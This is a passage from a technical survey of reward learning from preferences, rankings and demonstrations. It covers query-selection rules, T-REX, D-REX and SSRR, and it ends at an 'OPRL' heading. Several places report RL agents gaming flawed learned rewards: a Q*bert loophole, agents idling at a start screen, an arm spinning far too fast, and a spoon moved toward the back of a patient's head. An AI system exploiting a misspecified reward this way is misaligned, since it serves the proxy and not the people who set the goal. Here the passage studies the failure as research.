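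The effect of replacing scripted labels with human ones varies by data set. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests one query-free method with both kinds of label on seven data sets. The average score was slightly lower with human labels, at 75.5 compared with 78.6, but on one of the walking data sets it fell from 108.1 to 90.8. Scripted answers are also instant and free, so researchers can run budgets of 50,000 without finding out whether people would be willing to answer that many questions.

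The largest blind spot is that the true reward can itself be flawed. When Lee and colleagues trained the Walker on the benchmark's own reward, it learned to move on one leg and still earned the maximum score. They then gave 200 answers themselves, and the Walker learned to use both legs. A scripted teacher could not have taught this, because it judges behavior only by the benchmark's reward.

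## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

A query-driven method must choose which clips to show the teacher. A hundred recent episodes of a simulated walker, each 1,000 steps long, contain 2,000 non-overlapping 50-step clips, which form about 2 million pairs. The feedback budget covers only a few hundred of these pairs, so many methods score a large number of candidates and ask the teacher about only the highest-scoring ones.

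When a method that chooses its queries during training does well, the gain may come from continuing to ask for comparisons as the policy trains, from choosing those comparisons well, or from both. A method that asked about random pairs of recent clips could still get the first benefit. To test whether the selection rule helps, researchers have to change only that rule and keep the query budget, timing and learning algorithm the same.

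### Scoring a pair

Uniform sampling picks pairs at random. The other common rules draw a large random batch, score each pair in it and keep those with the highest scores. When the reward model is an ensemble of $M$ networks, network $m$ assigns probability $p_m$ to the teacher preferring the first clip of a pair $Q$, and $\bar p$ is the average of these probabilities.

Disagreement sampling, which the 2017 method used, scores a pair by the variance of the predictions:

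$$D(Q) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (p_m - \bar p)^2.$$

Entropy sampling, PEBBLE's default, scores a pair by how unpredictable the answer is:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The entropy of the predicted preference is 1 bit when the prediction is 50% and 0 when it is certain. The rule of choosing the comparisons with the highest entropy works with a single network's prediction or with the ensemble's average.

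Expected information gain subtracts the part of that unpredictability that the answer could not resolve:

$$I(Q) = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m).$$

The second term is the uncertainty that would remain even if one knew which network was right. The three rules can favour three different pairs, as in this invented example:

| Pair | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Disagreement | Entropy of the average | Information gain |
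|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | **1.00** | 0 |
| B | 80% | 60% | 40% | **0.027** | 0.97 | 0.083 |
| C | 99% | 99% | 75% | 0.013 | 0.44 | **0.112** |

Entropy sampling picks pair A, which might be two nearly identical clips. All three networks give each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, so neither answer would favour one network over another. Disagreement sampling picks B, where the predictions are furthest apart in percentage points. Information gain picks C. The teacher will probably prefer the first clip, but a preference for the second would strongly favour network 3, which gave that answer a 25% chance, over networks 1 and 2, which gave it 1%.

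None of these scores measures how much the answer will improve the agent, which is what the designer wants to know. PEBBLE (Lee et al.) explains that calculating this is intractable because it requires averaging over everything the updated policy might do.

### Choosing many pairs at once

PEBBLE asks up to 140 questions in a session before it refits the reward model. If the networks disagree about one kind of stumble, many of the highest-scoring pairs may show that same stumble, and the later answers will add little. Coverage sampling tries to avoid this by spreading the questions out. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues represent each pair as one long list of the states in both clips. From a random batch $G$, a greedy procedure then picks a set of pairs $C$ that keeps the following distance small:

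$$\max_{x \in G}\, \min_{c \in C} \lVert x - c \rVert.$$

One rule aims to choose pairs for the teacher so that no pair in the batch is far from the nearest chosen one. A hybrid rule first keeps the most uncertain pairs, then spreads the questions among them.

*B-Pref* compared six selection rules on Quadruped, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 answers and ten runs each. Disagreement and entropy did best. Coverage sampling did no better than random choice and took longer to compute. The distance measure may partly explain this, since two clips of the same gait that start half a stride apart can look very different as lists of joint angles.

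Uncertain pairs also led to more ties when the teacher could declare them, but agents trained on these pairs still scored higher. Ties are useful too, because they train the reward model to predict similar total rewards for the two segments.

### Does uncertainty help?

Results on other tasks are less favourable. Christiano and colleagues called their disagreement rule a crude approximation, and some tasks went better when they replaced it with random choice. In the PEBBLE experiments, Lee and colleagues compared random choice with disagreement and entropy sampling, using 1,400 answers and ten runs per task. Both uncertainty rules beat random choice on Quadruped, but neither helped on Walker or Cheetah. Lee and colleagues note that Ibarz and colleagues observed something similar with Atari agents in 2018.

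The robot-arm results were also mixed. The choice of rule made little difference on the two simpler tasks, Drawer Close and Window Open, but the uncertainty rules generally did better on the other four.

Selection therefore seems to help more on hard tasks, though this could partly be a ceiling effect. On Walker and Cheetah, PEBBLE with 1,400 answers already matches training on the true reward, so a better selection rule has little room to show an advantage. Testing the rules with only 100 or 200 answers would be more sensitive.

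### Questions that don't affect behaviour

The answer to a question can greatly reduce uncertainty about the reward without improving the agent's behaviour. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, note that information gain treats all uncertainty about the reward's parameters alike. Some parameters affect only a few unusual situations, and many different parameter settings lead to the same best behaviour. Questions that distinguish between those settings don't help if only behaviour matters.

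An earlier alternative, maximum regret, looks for two plausible rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$ that would be costly to confuse. If $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ are the best behaviours under each, the cost is

$$R_A(\xi_A) - R_A(\xi_B) + R_B(\xi_B) - R_B(\xi_A),$$

which the rule weights by how probable the two rewards are. The teacher then compares $\xi_A$ with $\xi_B$. If both rewards lead to the same behaviour, the cost is zero and the rule looks elsewhere. The drawback is that the algorithm has to find the best behaviour for every candidate reward, which in deep reinforcement learning could mean a full training run each time.

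Ellis and colleagues avoid this by letting the designer choose a measure $f$ of how similar two rewards are, such as whether they rank a set of clips in the same order. Their rule picks

$$\arg\max_Q \; \mathbb{E}_{q}\, \mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\big[f(R_w, R_{w'})\big],$$

where $q$ is the answer and $w$ and $w'$ are two sets of parameters drawn from what remains plausible after it. The best question is the one expected to leave the plausible rewards most alike in the chosen sense. They report improvements of up to 85% over information gain in learning rewards that transfer to a new setting. Their tests covered a synthetic environment, a simulated assistive robot and language data, and did not involve a policy that changed between questions.

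### Query-policy misalignment

When the policy is changing, a comparison can come too late to be useful. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this explains why choosing comparisons by the reward model's uncertainty often barely beats choosing at random. The replay buffer contains behaviour from many earlier policies, so the reward model may be most uncertain about a movement that the agent stopped making long ago. An answer about that movement does little to help with what the agent is learning now.

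They illustrated the problem with a point that has to move across a square to a goal. PEBBLE was limited to eight queries, made one at a time, about five-step clips. Under both uniform and disagreement sampling, most of the clips lay outside the region the current policy was visiting. When the clips came from the agent's latest behaviour instead, the agent learned to reach the goal faster.

To fix this, QPA chooses pairs at random from a small store of recent episodes. On most tasks the store holds 10 episodes, compared with 100 in the baseline PEBBLE runs. QPA also draws half of the critic's training data from these recent episodes and cuts 20 shorter pairs out of each labelled pair to give the reward model more examples.

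A simple bound motivates the focus on recent behaviour. Let $\epsilon$ be the average error of the learned reward over the states and actions that the current policy $\pi$ visits, and $\alpha$ the critic's average error in estimating returns under that learned reward. Then

$$\lVert Q_r^{\pi} - \hat Q_{\hat r}^{\pi} \rVert_{d^\pi} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha.$$

The left side is the average error in the agent's estimate of its own true return. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward error of 0.01 per step contributes at most 1. Reward errors in places the policy never visits do not contribute. But the bound covers only how well the agent evaluates what it already does. To improve, the agent must also judge actions it rarely takes, and the bound does not guarantee that those estimates are accurate.

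Hu and colleagues compared QPA with PEBBLE and with SURF, a 2022 method in which the reward model labels extra pairs itself when its prediction is confident. All three used the same number of answers from a scripted teacher. The table shows final scores averaged over five runs, with standard deviations for PEBBLE and QPA. The last two rows are success rates in percent.

| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
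|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 611 | 803 ± 133 | 949 |
| Cheetah, run | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 462 | 653 ± 109 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walk | 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 458 | 670 ± 302 | 925 |
| Quadruped, run | 1,000 | 410 ± 114 | 431 | 496 ± 139 | 660 |
| Humanoid, stand | 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 333 | 467 ± 32 | 503 |
| Drawer Open | 3,000 | 58 ± 41 | 47 | 65 ± 43 | 92 |
| Door Open | 3,000 | 80 ± 40 | 50 | 84 ± 15 | 100 |

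QPA has the highest average of the three in every row, but its lead is clearly larger than the spread between runs only on Walker. The table also tests the full QPA method, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the new selection rule. In separate runs on two Walker tasks and Cheetah, adding only that rule to PEBBLE still improved performance considerably. The clips it selected were also much more typical of the current policy, which supports the proposed explanation. On locomotion tasks, drawing 20% or 50% of the questions from the full replay buffer made QPA worse.

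Clips can be too recent to be useful. Storing only five episodes did not always help, perhaps because the clips were too similar for comparisons to be informative.

QPA's rule doesn't use uncertainty and needs only one reward network. Its success is therefore better evidence for asking about current behaviour than for finding the most informative pair. It also gives some support for asking questions during training, since questions about current behaviour can't all be answered beforehand. On the quadruped tasks, QPA at first learned faster than an agent trained with the true reward, then stalled after the questions stopped. When the questions continued throughout training, QPA often stayed ahead, though those runs also used more answers in total.

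The gain has not carried over to every benchmark. In Ni and colleagues' comparison on six Meta-World tasks, QPA did no better than PEBBLE on average. Those runs used only 250 to 1,000 answers, and in a door task, a robot arm that has not yet touched the door may have little recent behaviour worth comparing.

### Clips that are easy to tell apart

The selection rule in SENIOR is based on a different worry, that uncertain pairs may be hard for a person to judge. It first prefers clips in which the robot's gripper moves a lot. For two clips $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$, the motion score is

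$$m = \frac{1}{\sum_{p_t \in \sigma^0} \hat f_{\sigma^0}(p_t) + \sum_{p_t \in \sigma^1} \hat f_{\sigma^1}(p_t)},$$

where $\hat f_\sigma(p_t)$ estimates how crowded the gripper's positions in clip $\sigma$ are around position $p_t$. A gripper that hovers in one place gives a high density and a low score. The algorithm keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest scores, finds the main direction of movement in each clip and asks about the pairs whose directions differ most. It measures this by the product $d = v^0 \cdot v^1$ of the two direction vectors, where a low value means a large difference.

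Ni and colleagues estimate that SENIOR needs at most a quarter as many answers as the other methods they tested. On Door Lock, the version built on MRN reached nearly 100% success with 250 answers, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more. Policies trained in simulation with SENIOR also worked better on a real robot arm. Over 20 attempts at closing a box, they succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 10% to 35% for the other methods.

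Those results combine the selection rule with SENIOR's exploration bonus. When the team removed either part, the method still beat plain MRN on all six tasks. Selection contributed most on Door Lock, and exploration on Handle Press. The rule therefore seems to help, but it was meant to make clips clearer, which can't benefit a scripted teacher. The gain in simulation must have another cause, perhaps that the reward model sees more movement that matters to the task. Whether people make fewer mistakes on these pairs remains untested.

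### Better estimates of uncertainty

Uncertainty rules may disappoint because an ensemble of three networks measures uncertainty badly. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested a more careful estimate. A small reward network might have 5,000 weights, and tracking how uncertain they are, including how their errors are related, takes a matrix of 25 million numbers. Their method tracks only 200 directions in which the weights can vary, so its matrix has 40,000 numbers.

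The algorithm finds these directions by training the network briefly on eight answers and recording how its weights move. An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, then updates the estimate after each new answer. To choose a question, the algorithm draws 100 plausible networks from the estimate and computes the information gain of candidate pairs.

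The experiment compared chosen questions with random ones on 12 D4RL tasks, using 60 questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs and 12 runs per task. A scripted teacher made mistakes on roughly 5% to 15% of the pairs. Zhou and Biyik repeated the comparison with four other ways of representing uncertainty. The scores below measure how quickly the reward model learned to predict answers to new questions.

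| Estimate of uncertainty | Gain from choosing questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | +0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation (a bell curve around the trained weights) | +0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling many versions of the last layer | +0.03 | < 0.001 |
| Subspace filter | +0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout (switching off random units) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Choosing questions by information gain clearly helped three of the five methods, most of all the ensemble, but made no reliable difference to the new method, the subspace filter. With chosen questions, the filter beat the ensemble by 0.05. Even with random questions, it was about 0.04 ahead of an ensemble that chose its own, so improving how the model learned from each answer helped more than improving the choice of questions. The filter was also about five times faster than the ensemble.

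The rule for choosing questions also mattered. When Zhou and Biyik replaced information gain with disagreement or entropy, choosing questions no longer helped either of the two best methods.

All the questions came from old recordings and were asked before any policy was trained, so this is a query-free experiment. It separates the effect of selecting questions from the effect of continuing to ask them during training, but it can't test whether selection helps an agent whose behaviour keeps changing.

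### How strong the case for selection is

The case that choosing comparisons cleverly makes the reward model more accurate is moderate when a scripted teacher answers, but the case that it improves the final policy is much weaker. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards, all five methods had similar scores, close to or slightly below those from the true reward, even though their reward models clearly differed in how well they predicted answers. As in other D4RL experiments, good recordings may have made up for weaker rewards.

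Some query-driven experiments do show that the choice of questions affects the policy. Besides the Quadruped results, UBP2's average success fell by about seven percentage points without its rule for choosing questions, though the runs were noisy and the rule works alongside a planner. No experiment described here compares all the main rules across many tasks, with small budgets and a policy that is still learning.

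There is even less evidence from human annotators. Hu and colleagues used 100 answers from two people to train a Cheetah, and QPA beat PEBBLE, but this again compared the complete methods rather than just how they choose questions. Zhou and Biyik repeated their reward-learning test with crowd-sourced human answers, and none of the five methods did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the annotators wanted different things, which a model of a single teacher cannot represent.

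## Rewards learned from demonstrations and ranked trajectories

People can also convey a goal by doing the task themselves. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that would explain recordings of these demonstrations. These methods are query-free because people provide all their input before the policy trains. The methods differ in how far they let the agent depart from the demonstrator's behaviour, which affects how much the agent can outperform the demonstrator and how badly the learned reward can mislead the agent.

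### What a demonstration reveals

Learning a reward from demonstrations assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally, or nearly so, under some unknown reward. Even if that is true, many rewards fit the demonstrations, and Amin and Singh (2016) give three reasons in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, including the demonstrated one. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. Finally, two quite different rewards may lead to the same behaviour in the one environment where the demonstrations took place.

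Another way to get an equivalent reward is to pick any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and add a term to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a long run, each $\gamma\Phi(s')$ cancels against the $-\Phi(s)$ of the next step, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$ for the starting state. This changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that ambiguity does no harm when all the rewards that fit the data have the same optimal policies. But Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that rewards with the same optimal policies in one environment can have different ones when the environment changes. For example,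 if the added term favours turning left at a certain corner of a maze, it will mislead the agent in a mirror image of that maze.

A common response to ambiguity, according to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), is to add assumptions until only one reward fits. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that demonstrators choose somewhat randomly but favour behaviour with a higher return. A trajectory $\tau$ is the full sequence of states and actions in one run. If actions have predictable results, the model gives each trajectory the probability

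$$p_\theta(\tau) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \gamma^t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)}{\sum_{\tau'} \exp \sum_t \gamma^t r_\theta(s'_t,a'_t)},$$

and training looks for the reward parameters $\theta$ that make the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$ most probable:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

If a robot can take three routes with returns of 3, 2 and 0, the model predicts that a demonstrator chooses them about 71%, 26% and 4% of the time. Without the third route, the demonstrator would choose the first two 73% and 27% of the time, as in the Bradley-Terry model. A demonstration therefore works like a comparison in which one trajectory beats all the others at once.

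This assumption settles which behaviour goes with a given reward, but it doesn't separate rewards that differ only by a $\Phi$ term. It also requires a sum over every possible trajectory, which is far too many for a real robot. Fu and colleagues' method, AIRL, deals with both problems. It avoids the sum by training a second network, the discriminator, to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the policy's:

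$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi(a|s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The policy's reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which equals $f - \log\pi(a|s)$. As the policy learns to fool the discriminator, the discriminator trains on the policy's latest behaviour. The function $h$ absorbs the $\Phi$ term and leaves $g$ as the reward. The function $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic and meets a technical condition.

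GAIL, which Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, uses the same adversarial training with an unrestricted discriminator. This amounts to bringing the policy's distribution over states and actions as close as possible to the demonstrator's, with a bonus for randomness (*Matching Multiple Experts*, 2026). GAIL does not produce a reusable reward, because once the policy imitates the demonstrator perfectly, the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere.

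Both methods keep updating the reward while the policy trains, without querying a human. If the policy does something the demonstrator never did, the discriminator learns to give it a low reward. This guards against strange behaviour that a frozen reward model might score too highly. It also trains the agent to imitate the demonstrator, so the agent will perform poorly if the demonstrator did.

### T-REX: learning from a ranking

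*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) introduces T-REX, a method that aims to train an agent to outperform its demonstrator. T-REX takes demonstrations ranked from worst to best, all of which may be poor, and doesn't require the demonstrator's actions. A ranking of 12 demonstrations provides 66 ordered pairs, from which T-REX cuts thousands of pairs of clips. It labels the clip from the higher-ranked trajectory as better and fits the reward model with the same cross-entropy loss that query-driven methods use. Some labels are wrong because a poor run can contain a good stretch. T-REX then freezes the reward model and uses PPO to train a policy to maximize the learned reward.

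A reward learned from ranked runs has to fit the ranking rather than explain the demonstrator's behaviour. Suppose three runs of equal duration cover 2, 5 and 9 metres and are ranked by distance. A reward for forward speed fits the ranking and would give a still higher total to an agent that covered 50 metres. A constant reward can't fit it, because it gives all three runs the same total.

For the MuJoCo tests, the researchers took demonstrations from a PPO agent saved at regular points early in its training and ranked them by true reward. The table shows the average distance travelled for the weakest and strongest sets of demonstrations. BCO is an imitation method that, like T-REX, doesn't use the demonstrator's actions. The last column is for PPO trained on the true reward.

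| Task | Demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 57.1 | 26.3 | 199.1 |
| Hopper | 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper | 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 4.6 | 12.6 | 15.9 |
| Ant | 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 182.2 |
| Ant | 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 26.6 | 5.8 | 182.2 |

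T-REX outperformed the best demonstration on HalfCheetah and Hopper with every set of demonstrations, and on Hopper it did nearly as well as an agent trained on the true reward. It failed on Ant, where its agent trained with 40 demonstrations covered less than a seventh of the distance covered in the best demonstration. The agents' reward wasn't entirely learned, because it included the benchmark's penalty for large joint forces, but that penalty alone didn't make the robots move forward.

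T-REX doesn't need a perfect ranking. On Hopper, it tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the pairs. Brown and colleagues also replaced the true ranking with the order in which the learning agent had produced the demonstrations, and most results were similar. Recordings of someone gradually improving might therefore be enough without an explicit ranking.

### D-REX: making the ranking with noise

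*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces a second method, D-REX, which does not need ranked demonstrations. D-REX first trains a network to copy the demonstrator's action in each state (behavioural cloning). It then runs this clone many times, replacing a varying fraction $\epsilon$ of its actions with random ones. It ranks runs with less noise above runs with more, and uses T-REX to learn a reward from that ranking.

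A simple model shows why this might work. If the clone picks the best action with probability $\beta$, and there are many possible actions, the noisy clone picks a worse one with probability

$$1 - \beta(1-\epsilon).$$

A clone that chooses the right action 70% of the time would take bad actions 30% of the time without noise, 65% at half noise and 100% at full noise. The noise also helps show which features matter, because a feature that is equally common at every noise level is probably unrelated to the goal.

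Brown and colleagues prove that the learned policy will beat the demonstrator if

$$J(\pi^*|R^*) - J(\mathcal{D}|R^*) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is how far the demonstrations fall short of the best possible return. On the right, $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$ is the learned reward's largest error in any state (not the noise level), and $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how much the learned policy's behaviour differs from the best policy's. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest error of 0.05, the last term is 10, so the demonstrations must fall short by more than 10. The condition is easier to meet with a poor demonstrator, but checking it requires the true reward because the largest error may be in a state that no demonstration reaches.

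The D-REX paper also shows that rankings quickly reduce ambiguity about the reward. Each random, correct comparison rules out about half of the remaining wrong rewards, so seven would eliminate 99% of them. D-REX's comparisons are neither random nor certain to be correct, because they are between versions of one cloned policy with different amounts of noise added. The result is therefore better read as a reason to use rankings than as an estimate of how many comparisons D-REX needs.

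On MuJoCo, D-REX used one demonstration of 1,000 steps and generated 100 noisy runs from a policy cloned from it. On HalfCheetah, the demonstration's return was 188, and D-REX reached 973 while GAIL reached 85. On Hopper, D-REX averaged 2,072, compared with 1,168 for the demonstration and 2,700 for GAIL, but its results varied widely. These figures come from the best of three training runs. Choosing the best run requires the true reward, so a user without it can expect somewhat lower returns.

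### Atari scores and the reward for staying alive

The Atari demonstrations came from partly trained agents, with 12 ranked demonstrations per game for T-REX and 10 unranked ones for D-REX. The scores are again from the best of three runs. The last column shows a control from the D-REX experiments, in which the agent received a reward of +1 at every step whatever it did.

| Game | Best demonstration (T-REX) | T-REX | Best demonstration (D-REX) | D-REX | +1 per step |
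|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

T-REX beat its best demonstration on seven of eight games, and D-REX did so on six of seven. The imitation baselines were weak. GAIL scored zero or close to it on five of the eight games in the T-REX tests, and earlier work had found that similar methods do badly on Atari.

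The +1 agent learned nothing from demonstrations, yet it beat the best D-REX demonstration on Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert. Beating the demonstrator on those games is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned what the demonstrator wanted. Beating the demonstrator on Enduro and Seaquest is better evidence, because an agent can survive for a long time in those games by doing nothing, and the +1 agent scored almost no points. Both methods scored so highly on Q\*bert because they found repeatable ways to collect points. Brown and colleagues describe the one that D-REX used as a known loophole in the game.

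The researchers ran the +1 control because they suspected this problem. Their code maps the learned reward to a value between 0 and 1 before the agent receives it, so every extra step earns some reward. Some early D-REX agents sat at the start screen and collected small rewards indefinitely. They fixed this by adding four recordings of an agent doing nothing and ranking them last. The researchers acknowledge that this puts some knowledge of the task into the reward, and that doing nothing may be the best choice in a very dangerous task.

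T-REX's way of cutting clips also favours features that track time. On most of the Atari games, the clip from the better run never starts earlier than the clip from the worse one. This avoids comparing the end of a bad game with the opening of a good one and encourages a reward that rises as the game progresses. But it also means that anything that changes steadily during a game helps predict the label. To block the easiest shortcuts, the researchers hid the score, the number of lives and displays such as Seaquest's oxygen meter. On Pong, T-REX still learned to prefer long games that neither side won clearly.

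T-REX had mixed results with human demonstrations and rankings. Using 12 demonstrations by novice players, which the researchers ranked by true score, it beat the best player on Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. It scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge and did worse than the average player on Ms Pacman, both maze games with several goals to balance. In another test, crowd workers watched pairs of agents' demonstrations on video and judged which was better. The majority judgment was right for 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX beat the best demonstration on five of eight games. On Enduro, where accuracy was lowest, its score fell from 587 to almost nothing. It did well on Beam Rider with only 63% accuracy, perhaps because staying alive is nearly enough to score well in that game.

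Brown and colleagues contrast T-REX's 66 comparisons with the 3,400 queries that Ibarz and colleagues' 2018 method made after starting from demonstrations. T-REX scored higher on three of the seven games that both methods played and lower on the other four. The demonstrations and learning algorithms also differed, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the later queries.

### When more noise isn't worse

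D-REX depends on noise making the clone perform worse. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that this may not hold in more complex tasks. Brown and colleagues tested it on two MuJoCo tasks and seven Atari games and found that performance fell almost steadily as noise increased. However, a clone without any noise can get stuck in games such as Breakout, where it may never launch a new ball, so they gave even the top-ranked Atari runs 2% random actions.

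Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) raise a different objection in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*: D-REX uses the order of the noise levels but not their size. They prove that for three runs with 0%, 50% and 100% noise, the loss is lowest when the middle run's return is exactly halfway between the other two. The same would be true at 0%, 1% and 100%, although a run with 1% noise should be almost as good as one with none.

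SSRR first uses a version of AIRL to get a rough reward and a policy. It then adds noise to the policy, fits an S-shaped curve to the drop in estimated return as the noise increases, and trains a new reward to match that curve. Its final returns were 2,853 on HalfCheetah (from 1 demonstration), 3,298 on Hopper (from 4) and 3,944 on Ant (from 10), compared with 1,619, 1,574 and 2,185 for D-REX. For each method, the researchers trained the policy on whichever of five learned rewards best matched the true reward, a choice that a real user couldn't make.

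The curve may not explain most of that gain. When D-REX learned from the same noisy runs as SSRR, its reward's correlation with the true reward on Hopper rose from about zero to 0.88, close to SSRR's 0.94. A large gap remained only on Ant. *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2023) describes a later study that attributed SSRR's success mainly to the rule that more noise means worse performance, rather than to the exact curve. If so, ranking trajectories in the wrong order should do more harm than spacing them incorrectly.

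### Rewards that fail outside the demonstrations

Even a correct ranking can produce a reward that fails on new behaviour. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, made noisy runs much as D-REX does, but from an expert policy, and labelled the pairs with the true reward. With 52,326 pairs for each task, the learned reward predicted between 93% and 98% of new comparisons correctly. Policies trained on it did badly:

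| Simulated task | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 1% | 97% |

These policies scored higher under the learned reward than policies trained on the true reward did, so the reward was at fault, not the training. In the reaching task, speed had a weak positive correlation with reward in the recordings, and the network gave it a small positive weight. The policy then spun the arm far faster than in any recording, so the small weight produced a large reward. In the feeding task, nearly every run approached the patient's mouth from the front. The network rewarded moving the spoon in that direction instead of bringing it close to the mouth, and the robot moved it towards the back of the patient's head.

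Tien and colleagues tried penalising the policy for leaving the range of the recorded behaviour, but performance got even worse. The team, which includes Daniel Brown, the first author of the T-REX and D-REX papers, recommends data with better coverage and methods that ask people for more feedback.

Learning many rewards at once can reveal the problem without asking anyone. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) extends T-REX to do this. It trains most of the network once, then samples 100,000 sets of weights for the last layer that fit the ranking to varying degrees. For an Atari game with 66 preference labels, this takes about five minutes on a laptop. The method then calculates a policy's return under every sampled reward and reports a low percentile, such as the fifth. A policy that does well under only some of the rewards gets a low score,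 which is a reason to distrust it. But all the sampled rewards share the same lower layers, which were trained only on the demonstrations, so the rewards may all miss the same thing.

### Demonstrations and video in 2025 and 2026

Recent work relies on time more explicitly. Later frames in a video of someone completing a task usually show more progress, so the order of the frames can replace the ranking. *TimeRewarder* (2025) learns to estimate how far apart in time two frames are and uses this as a measure of progress. It needs no record of the demonstrator's actions, and videos of people can help train robots. In its tests, the learned reward worked better than the environment designers' handwritten rewards. It works less well on tasks with frequent back-and-forth motion, probably because similar frames appear both early and late.

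*Rank-Then-Act* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that process both images and text. The training signal measures how well a ranking of frames by progress matches their true order. The agents receive no reward from the environment, but they reached high success rates in games and continuous control tasks. The paper suggests that learning from video alone reduces the risk of reward hacking. This approach avoids mistakes in hand-written rewards, but estimated progress is also a proxy for the goal, and expert videos contain few examples of the failures that an agent might discover.

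*Imitating the Imperfect* criticises T-REX and D-REX for optimising a fixed reward in states that the demonstrations never covered. It instead estimates each demonstrator's skill from a mixed set of recordings, which requires neither human rankings nor D-REX's assumption about noise.

Other researchers use human judgements in a different form. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) presents a method that learns from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". The method matched or beat earlier rating-based and comparison-based methods on simulated robots, with both human and simulated ratings. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) combines ranked demonstrations with preferences and finds that using several kinds of feedback together often works better than using one.

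Query-free learning from demonstrations can produce agents that outperform their demonstrators on many standard control tasks. The evidence for this is strongest on tasks with steady, visible progress, such as running forward, and weakest on mazes and tasks with several competing goals. Video has made suitable data much easier to find.

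## Rewards learned from a fixed set of comparisons

T-REX and D-REX need no human feedback once policy training starts, but the policy still has to act in the environment to learn. In a hospital or on an expensive robot, that may be too risky. A stricter kind of query-free method avoids this interaction by learning both the reward and the policy from recordings of past behaviour.

The pipeline starts with recorded states and actions without rewards. A person or a scripted teacher compares pairs of clips from these recordings. A reward model learns from these comparisons, usually through the Bradley-Terry formula, and then assigns a reward to every recorded step, including the many outside the compared clips. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on the recordings with those rewards.

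The last step is difficult because the agent can't test actions. If its critic wrongly gives a high value to an action that never occurs in the recordings, no experience will correct the mistake. Offline algorithms therefore keep the policy close to the recorded actions or give low values to unfamiliar ones. This pessimism is meant to guard against errors in the critic, but it can also hide errors in the reward, which makes many published results hard to interpret.

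### OPRL

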